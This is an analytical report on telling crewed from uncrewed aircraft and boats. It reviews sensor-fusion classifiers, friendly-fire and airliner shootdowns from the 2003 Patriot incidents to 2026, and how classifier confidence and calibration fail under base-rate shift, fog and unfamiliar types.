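Engineers combine sensors because each has different weaknesses. Fog can block a camera's view but has little effect on radar. A microphone can pick up a drone behind a tree, though city noise may drown out the drone's sound. *A Multimodal Transformer Approach for UAV Detection and Aerial Object Recognition* (Larrat, 2025) reported 98% accuracy for a system that used radar, sound, and visible and infrared video to tell drones, aeroplanes, helicopters and birds apart.

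That figure probably overstates what the system can do. Larrat had few recordings, in most cases 40 for each kind of sensor, so he copied them until each kind had 200. He then shuffled them and split them into training and test sets, so the test set almost certainly contained copies of recordings the system had trained on. A system can score well on those by memorising them. The drones in the video recordings were also no more than 200 metres away.

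*Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder* (2025) gives a better idea of how such a system fails. With clean recordings, a combination of radar and sound detected drones and identified their types with 100% accuracy. After the researchers added noise, it still detected drones with 94% accuracy, but its accuracy at identifying the type fell to 39%. If a system inferred from the type whether anyone was on board, its answer under those conditions would be little better than a guess whenever the possible types included one with a pilot.

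Even without noise, a classifier can recognise only the types it has learned. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) notes that many drones encountered in practice are missing from the training data. Its proposed method identifies drones by their radio signals and can also report that a signal matches none of the known types. In a test with 25 types of drone, it was about 95% accurate on known types and 96% accurate when the test included unknown ones. An "unknown" label is better than forcing every object into a familiar category, but it doesn't show whether the object has a cockpit, so whether anyone is on board remains uncertain.

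### Flight plans and corridors

Much of the best evidence about people on board comes from paperwork. The standard international flight plan has a space for the number of people on board. The office that receives the plan usually keeps that part and provides it if rescuers need it, so it doesn't appear on a radar operator's screen. An air-defence unit can more easily find out when and on what route an airliner is due. A contact that matches the schedule, route and transponder code is very likely to be that airliner, with passengers inside.

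A contact that matches no known flight is less informative than one that does. Many private flights don't need a flight plan, and pilots leave their planned routes because of storms, faults and navigational errors. In 2026, a fighter nearly shot down a crewed Lithuanian ultralight in a place where the military was looking for drones. Flying inside a civil corridor doesn't prove that an aircraft has a crew, since a drone can cross a corridor too.

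Weather can send aircraft where nobody expected them, although it doesn't affect flight plans and schedules directly. Fighting has a similar effect, and can also cut the telephone and data links that bring flight plans to the people who need them.

### Types that operate both ways

In April 2024, Ukraine attacked a factory in Yelabuga, Russia, that made Shahed drones. TWZ's *Russia’s Shahed-136 Factory Attacked By Light Plane Converted Into A Drone* describes a light aircraft, built for a pilot, flying low into a building. The Kyiv Post said it resembled an Aeroprakt A-22, a civilian aircraft widely used around the world, and put the distance from Ukraine at 1,265 km. Another attack in April 2025 used a similar aircraft. In *Alabuga April 2025 Post Attack Analysis and Defensive Site Identification*, the Institute for Science and International Security judged that this aircraft had probably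 been converted in the same way, with remote control and a large explosive charge inside the airframe.

Even a radar that could identify every A-22 without error could not show which of them had pilots. An A-22 converted into a drone has the same wings, engine and propeller as an ordinary one, and the changes that matter are mostly inside. The share of A-22s with someone on board also varies widely from place to place. Near a flying club it may be close to 100%, while among A-22s heading for a Russian arms factory in wartime it may be close to zero. A system that learned a correct rule in one of these places could make a fatal mistake in the other, even if it always identified the type correctly.

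Converted aircraft may also be reusable. TWZ's *Ukraine Appears To Be Using Light Planes Converted Into Reusable Bomber Drones* describes a Skyranger, another light aircraft, that crashed with a bomb attached. Its optical system suggested that Ukraine intended it to drop bombs and return. An observer therefore couldn't rely on a one-way flight into a target to identify a converted aircraft, because this one would have flown back as a piloted aircraft would.

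The QF-16, a retired F-16 fighter that the US Air Force converted into a target for missile tests, is an even clearer case. It flies with a pilot for training and without one when crews fire live missiles at it (Eglin Air Force Base, *53rd squadron delivers manned, unmanned aerial target support*). Before the first uncrewed flight, on 19 September 2013, a pilot carried out the normal checks and then climbed out (Valencia, 2013, *First unmanned QF-16 flight takes place*).

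Software is already good at recognising aircraft like this in satellite pictures. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) describes a model with 22 classes, including the F-16, the F-22 and the B-52, that was more than 95% accurate on almost all of them. Even perfect accuracy would not show whether a particular QF-16 had a pilot. The people who run the missile range know because they keep a schedule and can see who gets into the cockpit, but nobody would have that information about an enemy's aircraft.

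Fast boats pose the same problem, because a small boat's hull and engine may be identical with and without a crew. Houthi forces in Yemen, for example, have turned ordinary small craft into remotely controlled explosive boats. On radar, either version appears as a small object moving quickly among the waves. But many small boats have open decks, so a camera that gets close enough can sometimes show the people on board, and their presence doesn't have to be inferred from the type of boat.

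Detecting a person on deck shows that someone is on board at that moment. Detecting nobody is weaker evidence that the boat is empty, because a person may be in a cabin, below the gunwale or hidden by spray. That evidence also goes out of date. For example, an image showing nobody on the drone boats off Oman would have been out of date once the boats picked up aircrew.

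## Crewed aircraft mistaken for missiles and drones

Several times since 2003, armed forces have fired on crewed aircraft that they mistook for missiles or drones. A person usually made the decision to fire, but relied on tracks that a computer had processed and sometimes labelled. These cases therefore show how mistakes happen when people and machines share the work, and are only indirect evidence of how a fully autonomous weapon would perform. The shooting down of Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 was different because the crew of the American cruiser thought there were people on board. The American Homefront Project (2025) recounts that they mistook the plane for a descending F-14 fighter, although the U.S. Naval Institute reports that it was sending an airliner's transponder code. They did not realize that it was carrying 290 civilians.

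### The British Tornado

In the first days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed its pilot and navigator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

The battery's radar was tracking an object that had begun to descend and seemed to be coming straight at the radar. The Patriot computer compared the object's flight with a stored description of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, and displayed the symbol for one. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew believed a missile was about to destroy their radar, and they had about a minute to decide what to do.

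Few of the signs that the Tornado was a friendly aircraft reached the crew. It was following the published speed and height for aircraft returning to its base, so someone with a view of the whole airspace might have recognised it as a friendly jet whose transponder had failed. But the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, a simple unencrypted form of IFF that all the coalition aircraft used, so the battery could use only the encrypted Mode 4. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have changed its classification as the Tornado's flight path changed.

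The inquiry found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement when they launched the missile. They had accepted a computer's identification of the target, as their training encouraged. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They practised against generic threats and had little training on false alarms.

The inquiry blamed the stored description of an anti-radiation missile as well as the crew's training. Programmers had based the description on the many types available worldwide, which made it broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The inquiry thought they should have based it on the missiles Iraq was known to have. A narrower description might have missed a missile that Iraq had acquired in secret, but the battery was operating near a busy air base where jets landed every day.

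The Tornado's crew didn't know that they had a transponder problem. Ground staff had tested the transponder before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. The inquiry concluded that a power failure had probably disabled it, and found that some such failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. It found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any IFF signal during the mission. The coalition had a procedure for aircraft with failed transponders, but crews could use it only if they knew about the failure. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off.

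*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and concluded that the crew had fired under existing procedures. The British inquiry accepted both points but also counted the procedures among the causes.

The British explanation is more convincing, because the transponder's failure was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war and that many training exercises had shown the same weakness. If operators follow a rule that counts a missing transponder reply as evidence of a missile, and friendly aircraft are known to sometimes fail to reply, the operators will eventually kill a friendly crew.

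### The F/A-18 and the missile that wasn't there

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot system shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the most detailed account of how it happened. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led the Army's study of the human errors behind both shootdowns.

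Electromagnetic interference produced a false radar track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at battalion headquarters, believed the report and wanted to be ready to respond.

After the Tornado incident, commanders had left the batteries in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it, but kept the launchers on standby as a safeguard for this situation. Nothing could launch until a person returned a launcher to ready status, which was supposed to give people a second look. The tactical director either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. He ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare, and the first available launcher fired.

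The interceptor was a PAC-3, which uses its own small radar to find the target near the end of its flight. It searched for a ballistic missile, detected the F/A-18 and hit it. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at an aircraft.

An Army board later decided there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and obvious hindsight bias, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The military took more than 20 months to release its investigation, according to a 2004 news report by Thomas Ricks in the AI Incident Database. White's father, who had flown in combat in Vietnam, said he did not hold the young operators responsible.

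Of the cases here, this one came closest to a machine deciding to fire. A person gave an order that led to the launch, but nobody intended to launch. The safeguard made matters worse in one respect because, with it in place, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to shoot.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the F/A-18 as misclassified as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the battery had classified a false track, and the F/A-18 happened to be nearby. On that account, even perfect recognition of F/A-18s might not have prevented the mistake. Sari calls the missing step individuation, which means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that somebody examined.

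### How automatic Patriot was

Patriot has an automatic mode and a semi-automatic one, in which an operator must authorise each shot. Hawley traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there would be no airliners or returning fighters. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where both fly. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use the automatic mode.

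In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews had to intercept Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too quickly for people to manage each step, and the Army gained great confidence in Patriot's automatic mode. Operational tests had already shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but Hawley's 2007 report found that operators' training didn't include this information. Hawley had also written a paper in 1992 warning about overreliance on automation. Years later, a member of the investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

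Accounts of the Tornado case describe the crew's role differently. According to the British inquiry, the crew made a decision and launched a missile, while the Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol largely automatic. Both can be true if the crew had the authority to refuse but no independent way to judge the computer's output. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, whatever mode it is in.

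After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. This protected pilots, but Hawley thought it took Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles would often arrive before the controllers could approve a shot. No more missiles came, so the new rule did no harm. The Army also added confusing cases like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

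Pilots could make the same kind of mistake about people on the ground. In a third incident in 2003, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy air-defence site, according to the Defense Science Board.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea, hitting one. Its two crew members ejected and survived. The Navy released its investigation in December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out.

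The ship was in the strike group of the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which had launched its first attack on Houthi forces in Yemen hours earlier. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected. An official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* said the strike group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. There were also reports of more drones in the air.

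Much of the equipment that could have identified the jets was working badly. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had limited its main radar's coverage while a helicopter landed, and that a radar plane overhead also had radar problems. The ship's IFF equipment had failed repeatedly during the deployment. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been unreliable for weeks and went down completely for about three hours that evening. The returning F/A-18s appeared on the ship's screens as unknown contacts.

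The team in the ship's combat information centre believed the contacts were anti-ship cruise missiles. According to Marine Corps Times, they also thought all friendly aircraft had already landed. If that had been true, any fast, unidentified contact would have been more likely to be hostile.

There was plenty of evidence that the jets were friendly. They were returning from a mission to the carrier that had sent them, and one was a tanker that had just refuelled the other. The Washington Times (2025) quotes investigators who found "multiple data points" that should have shown the watch team that the aircraft were friendly. The ship's IFF system was faulty, so the missing replies were not evidence that the aircraft were hostile, but a new shift had just taken over and its members didn't know about the fault.

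The Tornado's transponder had failed, while here the fault was on the side that sent the identification query. In both cases, the people deciding whether to fire saw a contact that didn't reply.

The ship's captain decided to fire, and the ship launched two missiles within about a minute. The crew of the first jet saw the missile rise and assumed it was going after a drone, until it turned towards them. The crew of the second jet watched the first one explode, lit their afterburners and waited with a hand on the ejection handle. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it, as Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) reports.

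According to Marine Corps Times, the first sign of trouble at strike group headquarters came when a military lawyer noticed friendly markings on what the display had shown as an enemy missile. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, the officer running the headquarters watch gave no order to hold fire. Information that could have protected the second jet was available, but nobody gave the order in time.

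Investigators concluded that the captain's decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", and that people at several levels could have prevented it. They found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time. By contrast, the crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide and little information.

The investigators also blamed the strike group's preparation. The cruiser had operated with the strike group for only seven of the previous 45 days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). A shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser's crew did not help plan that night's strikes, and many of its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return.

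The Navy's press summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, cohesion and the crew's failure to challenge the decision, but none of the equipment faults. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected other warships too, and the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis combat system since the shootdown. Investigators blamed the captain, perhaps rightly, but replacing him would not have fixed the software on the other ships.

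### Ukraine International flight 752

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down a Ukrainian Boeing 737 minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, in retaliation for the killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Iranian forces expected the United States to strike back.

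The weapon was a Tor-M1, a short-range air-defence vehicle with its own radar. Binnie reports in *Misaligned Iranian air defence system shot down Ukrainian airliner* that its crew had recently moved it and failed to realign it, so every bearing it measured was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was flying west, away from the airport. According to a passage from Iran's final report published in Sawt Beirut International, the operator instead saw a target approaching Tehran from the southwest at fairly low altitude.

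In 2019, the Guards commander Amir Ali Hajizadeh said that Iran had chosen to spare a crewed American patrol plane. Three days after the shootdown, he said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The civil investigators referred less specifically to a "hostile target", according to Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims*. The operator therefore probably thought the target was uncrewed.

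The military already had the best evidence against the missile theory. AIN's *Iran Says Air Defense System Failings Caused PS752 Shootdown* (2020) reports that the airport had cleared the flight's departure with the military's air-defence coordination centre, so somebody in the military knew that an airliner was taking off. But the operator could not reach his commanders and, according to Hajizadeh, had about ten seconds to decide.

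The operator fired without the approval that Iranian procedures required, then fired a second missile, which investigators said probably did no further damage to the aircraft. Software may have processed the radar signal, but a human decided to fire.

Iran's civil aviation authority described a chain of errors and argued that preventing any one of them would have saved the flight. The battery was misaligned, its communications failed, and its operator misidentified the target and fired without permission. The Jersey Evening Post points out that the authority did not acknowledge that the troops were expecting an American attack, although this expectation helps explain why the operator misidentified the target.

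Canada, which lost 55 citizens, doubted that Iran's account was complete. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau wrote that Canadian intelligence had forced Iran to admit that one of its missiles was responsible. Canadian investigators agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target, but stressed that only Iran had full access to the evidence and witnesses. A government investigating its own forces has reason to blame a misaligned radar and a single operator rather than examine why it left the airspace open to civilian flights that night.

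A better classifier would have been of limited use to this operator. Because of the misalignment, it would have received a track of an object flying towards the capital, and it might have accurately classified that track as a threat. It might still have detected that the object's size and speed suited an airliner. The crew most needed a check that the radar's picture matched reality, such as a comparison with the known positions of scheduled flights.

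### Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, three days after the Gettysburg incident, an Azerbaijani Embraer 190 carrying 67 people was flying from Baku to Grozny, in the Russian republic of Chechnya, while Ukrainian drones were attacking the region. Something damaged the aircraft near Grozny, and its controls began to fail. The crew crossed the Caspian Sea and tried to land at Aktau in Kazakhstan, but the aircraft crashed nearby, killing 38 people.

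Little is publicly known about what Russian radars showed. The tracking service Flightradar24 reported that interference with satellite navigation had caused the airliner to transmit bad position data. Armed forces jam satellite navigation to throw drones off course, so a measure against drones may have made the airliner harder to identify. A scheduled flight to a local airport should still have been easy to find in the civil air traffic system.

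The accounts differ most on what the Russian crew believed. In October 2025, President Vladimir Putin told Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, that Russian forces had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that night. He said two Russian missiles had exploded about ten metres from the airliner, possibly because they self-destructed, and also mentioned technical faults in the air-defence system. On this account, nobody mistook the airliner for a target, and it was simply too close when missiles meant for drones exploded.

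Press reports suggest that the crew aimed at the airliner. In the days after the crash, Azerbaijani sources told Reuters that a Russian Pantsir-S air-defence system had hit it. In July 2025, the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published a letter that it attributed to the commander of a Pantsir crew. According to the letter, he was in touch with his superiors by mobile phone, fog prevented him from seeing the target, and he fired two missiles after receiving an order. If the letter is genuine, the crew tracked the airliner as a blip, and the superior who told them to shoot could not see it either.

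Kazakhstan led the investigation because the aircraft crashed there. Its preliminary report, published in February 2025, described numerous holes in the tail and fuselage made by objects that struck the aircraft from outside, but did not identify the weapon. This damage is evidence against a bird strike, which the pilots suspected at first, but it can't show what was on a Russian radar screen.

The ten-metre distance supports Putin's version less than it may seem to. Missiles of this type explode close to their target and spray it with fragments, so an explosion ten metres away is roughly what one would expect if the airliner had been the target. Two missiles aimed at drones could also have exploded there, but only with an unusual malfunction or a drone flying almost alongside the airliner. The evidence therefore favours a mistaken identification, though less firmly than in the other airliner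 case, where Iran admitted to one.

If the crew mistook the airliner for a drone, a better identification check might have saved it. That check would not have helped if they correctly identified a drone and the missile went astray. In that case, the only reliable protection would have been to keep airliners away. Aliyev complained that Russia closed the airspace only after the aircraft had been hit.

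### Newer cases with missing explanations

Danish soldiers at Borris, in western Jutland, fired 43 shots at a supposed drone in September 2025, the same month that drone sightings closed Copenhagen Airport. The incident shows that people can start shooting at something in the sky even when no missile system has classified it. It is weaker evidence that people mistake crewed aircraft for drones, since a supposed drone can also be a star or a bird.

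On 2 March 2026, in the first days of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected and survived. US Central Command said that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones had been attacking at the time. According to early press reports, the shooter was a Kuwaiti F/A-18, which would mean that one pilot misidentified three aircraft. No one has publicly explained what the shooter thought the F-15Es were, whether their transponders were working or what the Kuwaitis had been told about American flights. In December, Slayton (2026) still listed the three losses only as friendly fire in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*.

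The American F-16 whose pilot was rescued by a drone boat went down on 4 December 2026. Two days later, Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) describes this as the military's first public explanation. People familiar with the incident told Gordon that the shooter was probably another F-16, and that both jets had been defending ships and American forces against Iranian missiles and drones.

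The second pilot may have mistaken the first pilot's F-16 for a drone, but Central Command has not said so. The pilot might also have taken the jet for an Iranian aircraft, or fired at a real drone with a missile that homed in on the F-16 instead, as happened to the F/A-18 in 2003. Slayton notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the F-16 directly. Central Command's assessment is preliminary, and a full investigation is under way. Until its findings are released, neither this case nor the Kuwaiti one is evidence that somebody mistook a crewed aircraft for an uncrewed one.

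### Comparing the causes

Four causes come up repeatedly in the investigations. The table leaves out Borris, where too little is known about the circumstances.

| Case | Expectation of attack | Missing or ignored identification signals | Time pressure | Poor sharing of tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Crew was watching for Iraqi missiles | Transponder silent, Mode 1 codes not loaded | About a minute | Battery had no direct link to headquarters |
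| F/A-18, 2003 | System reported a ballistic missile | Battery was tracking a false target, not the jet | Severe, as with any ballistic missile | Headquarters and batteries understood an order differently |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Houthi missiles and drones had just attacked | Ship's IFF faulty, new shift unaware | Some, but investigators thought there was enough time | Data link unreliable, return plan poorly understood |
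| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | Troops expected an American strike | Cleared departure unknown to the operator | About ten seconds, according to Iran | Operator could not reach his commanders |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, 2024 | Ukrainian drones were attacking | Interference corrupted position broadcasts | Not known | Reliance on mobile phones, if the published letter is genuine |
| F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026 | Iranian forces were attacking | Not known | Not known | Not known |
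| F-16 near Hormuz, 2026 | Iranian missiles and drones had just attacked | Not known | Not known | Not known |

The air defenders expected an attack in every case in the table, but that isn't necessarily the most important cause of their errors. Air defenders rarely fire unless they expect an attack, so the same would be true of almost all correct shootdowns. Expecting an attack explains why these crews were prepared to shoot, but not why they were wrong when others in the same position were right.

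Poor sharing of tracks is more informative, because in the cases investigated in detail, somebody on the same side usually knew what the aircraft was or could easily have found out. The carrier's crew knew its jets were returning, and an Iranian coordination centre had cleared the airliner's departure. In both cases, a working connection to those people would have helped more than better radar sensitivity at the point of firing. An autonomous weapon that lost its data link would be in the same position as the Patriot battery in Kuwait, but with nobody on board to question an odd radar picture.

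The Iranian operator had seconds to decide, while the Gettysburg's strike group had time to notice its mistake and still didn't stop the second missile. Giving people more time to decide helps only if they get useful information in that time.

These cases can't show how often such mistakes happen, because the error rate can look alarming or very low depending on what the shootdowns are divided by. The two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 made up 18% of the 11 American Patriot engagements in Hawley's 2007 report. But the Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units in the same war, which works out to about one loss per 20,000 flights. If every unit had observed every flight, there would have been nearly 2.5 million chances to make a mistake.

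Neither figure is an error rate for identification. Most of those flights probably never came close to matching a missile profile, and some may have matched one for a few seconds before anyone noticed. Calculating an error rate would require records of every time the system mislabeled a crewed aircraft, including times when the crew held fire. Armed forces seldom publish such records. The third aircraft that the Gettysburg tracked is known only because the ship had fired at two others, and the Lithuanian near-miss with an ultralight became public only because an army chief mentioned it on the radio months later. Correct identifications get even less attention. This set also excludes the opposite mistake, such as the failure to stop the drone that struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, in January 2024.

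The cases are also a biased sample. All the victims were friendly aircrew or civilians, because those are the deaths that lead to an inquiry. If a battery's crew shot down an enemy fighter they believed was a drone, the attack would normally be lawful and they would record a success. Nobody would have much reason to ask whether they had known about the pilot.

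## When a system's stated confidence can be trusted

In 2003, Patriot crews saw a symbol on a screen but had not been trained on how often the computer assigned the wrong one. Many newer classifiers also report a confidence level, such as 97% that an object is uncrewed. That number helps only if about 97 in 100 objects given that score are uncrewed where the system is used.

### Calibration and accuracy

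Accuracy is the share of a system's answers that are correct, while calibration concerns whether its stated confidence matches that share. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as:

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

A well-calibrated system can still be useless. If 99.8% of Corsair drone boats are empty, a system that reports 99.8% confidence that each one is empty is well calibrated, but it can't distinguish an empty boat from one that has just rescued a pilot. To be useful, confidence must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

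Accuracy can improve while calibration gets worse. Guo and colleagues found that the larger image classifiers of the 2010s made fewer mistakes than older ones but were far more overconfident. Their explanation is that once a network labels almost every training example correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, which also makes it more confident about new images that it gets wrong.

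The usual summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps by group size:

ECE = Σ (group size / total) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a system has labelled 100 objects as crewed or uncrewed, and someone has checked them all.

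| Stated confidence | Objects | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 30 | 24 | 80% | 0 |
| 99% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 0.09 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 0.055. This seems fairly low even though the largest gap is in the group where a weapon would be most likely to fire. At 99% confidence, one answer in 100 should be wrong, but in this group one in ten was. If the system had labelled all 50 of those objects uncrewed, five would have had someone on board. The ECE also gives overconfidence and underconfidence equal weight, although they put different people at risk.

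### The same classifier in two skies

A hypothetical classifier is right 95% of the time for both crewed and uncrewed objects. It classifies 1,000 objects over a front line full of drones, 50 of them crewed, and another 1,000 on a civil air route, 950 of them crewed.

| | Front line | Air route |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed objects | 50 | 950 |
| Uncrewed objects | 950 | 50 |
| Uncrewed objects labelled uncrewed | 902.5 | 47.5 |
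| Crewed objects labelled uncrewed | 2.5 | 47.5 |
| All objects labelled uncrewed | 905 | 95 |
| Share of these that are crewed | 0.28% | 50% |

The label "uncrewed" is wrong about once in 360 cases over the front line but half the time on the air route, even though the sensor and software are the same.

The classifier labels 95% of uncrewed objects and 5% of crewed ones "uncrewed", so the label multiplies the odds that an object is uncrewed by 95/5, or 19. Over the front line, those odds rise from 19 to 1 to 361 to 1, while on the air route they rise from 1 to 19 to only 1 to 1. For the label to be as reliable on the air route as over the front line, the classifier could mislabel only about one crewed aircraft in 7,200, instead of one in 20, while still recognising 95% of the uncrewed ones.

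A pilot has the same 5% chance of being labelled uncrewed in both airspaces. The front-line figure is low because few pilots are there, so the front line is "safe" only in the sense that whoever fires is unlikely to hit one.

If engineers calibrated this classifier over the front line, it would report about 99.7% confidence whenever it labelled an object uncrewed. If they then moved it to the air route, it would still report 99.7% but be right only half the time. Correcting for a new base rate takes one multiplication, as long as the classifier's error rates stay the same and the new base rate is known. Those conditions are hard to meet in wartime. The Iranian operator who shot down the Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was expecting missiles while scheduled flights were still operating.

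### New scenes, unknown types and deception

Error rates often change as well. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to recognise 40 types of civilian vehicle in synthetic aperture radar images, detailed pictures of the ground built from radar echoes. The network was 96.8% accurate on new images from the two plain scenes used in training, but 22.8% accurate in factory, city and woodland scenes.

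Shaya then trained networks on images with the vehicle blanked out. They still identified the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, because the background indicated which vehicle it was, but only 6.9% of the time in new ones. Blanking out the background instead of the vehicle raised accuracy in the new scenes to 30.8%. A network that judged occupancy could pick up a similar shortcut, for example by learning that boats in harbours have people on board and small boats far out at sea don't. It would score well in typical cases but would wrongly judge a drone boat to be empty when it was carrying someone it had rescued at sea.

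Accuracy also fell as the radar's downward viewing angle moved further from those used in training. It averaged 57% when the angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

Results on military vehicles are just as uneven. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested one classifier on three public videos from Ukraine. Its accuracy was 81%, 88% and 45%, and the researchers link the differences to video quality. An earlier study from the same Dutch institute, TNO, shows how a test on good pictures can mislead. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues gave an image model extra training on military vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88%. Averaged across all levels of simulated snow, its accuracy rose only from about 30%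 to 32%. The paper reports that the model became less robust to snow, but it measures robustness relative to accuracy on clear images, which had risen much more.

A fall in accuracy would be less dangerous if confidence fell with it. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested this with five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They added simulated fog to 1,000 photographs and had the models pick the right name for an object from four options. In the thickest fog, all five were no more accurate than chance, but four still had an average confidence of 68% to 84%, based on the probabilities they assigned to the options. Confidence in those four did not drop the way accuracy had until visibility fell at least six times further.

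Accuracy collapsed at a visibility of 12 to 16 metres, roughly the distance to the objects in a typical photograph. The fog model depends only on the ratio of distance to visibility, so for a boat two kilometres away, accuracy would collapse at a visibility of around two kilometres. A widely used set of fog tests would have missed this because its five levels correspond to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres, at which the models did almost as well as on clear images.

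Objects of a type that was never in the training data cause a different failure. According to *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), an object detector may give such an object a familiar label with high confidence or fail to detect it. Shaya simulated an incomplete reference library by leaving ten types of vehicle out of the training images for one viewing angle. In the hardest version, the network recognised the missing types 9% of the time and labelled 89.5% of their images as a vehicle that was in the library. Recognition rose to 22.4% when no type had training images at that angle. Training on the partly filled library had apparently led the network to label anything seen from that angle as one of the vehicles it had been shown from there.

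Deception is harder to allow for, because an enemy can choose which cases the system sees. Calibration describes how often a system is right over an ordinary mix of objects. If an army builds decoys that resemble what the system recognises most confidently, the errors will be concentrated where confidence is highest, and earlier tests can't predict how many there will be. The law of war permits decoys and camouflage, though it forbids pretending to be a civilian in order to kill. If weapons were programmed to spare vehicles that seemed occupied, armies would have a reason to make empty vehicles look occupied, which would make signs of a driver weaker evidence that someone is inside.

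### Confidence that a model puts into words

Language models and vision-language models can state their confidence in words as well as assign probabilities to possible answers. None of the following studies tested a targeting system, but they show how much a model's stated confidence, such as "90% sure", can differ from how often it is right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 large language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability for each answer. They scored the models with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing at random while admitting it would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a single human volunteer, while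 five models did worse than the honest guesser. The study stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. That claim is weak for the top two, whose scores are identical to three decimal places, but the spread among the others supports the broader point that calibration needs its own test.

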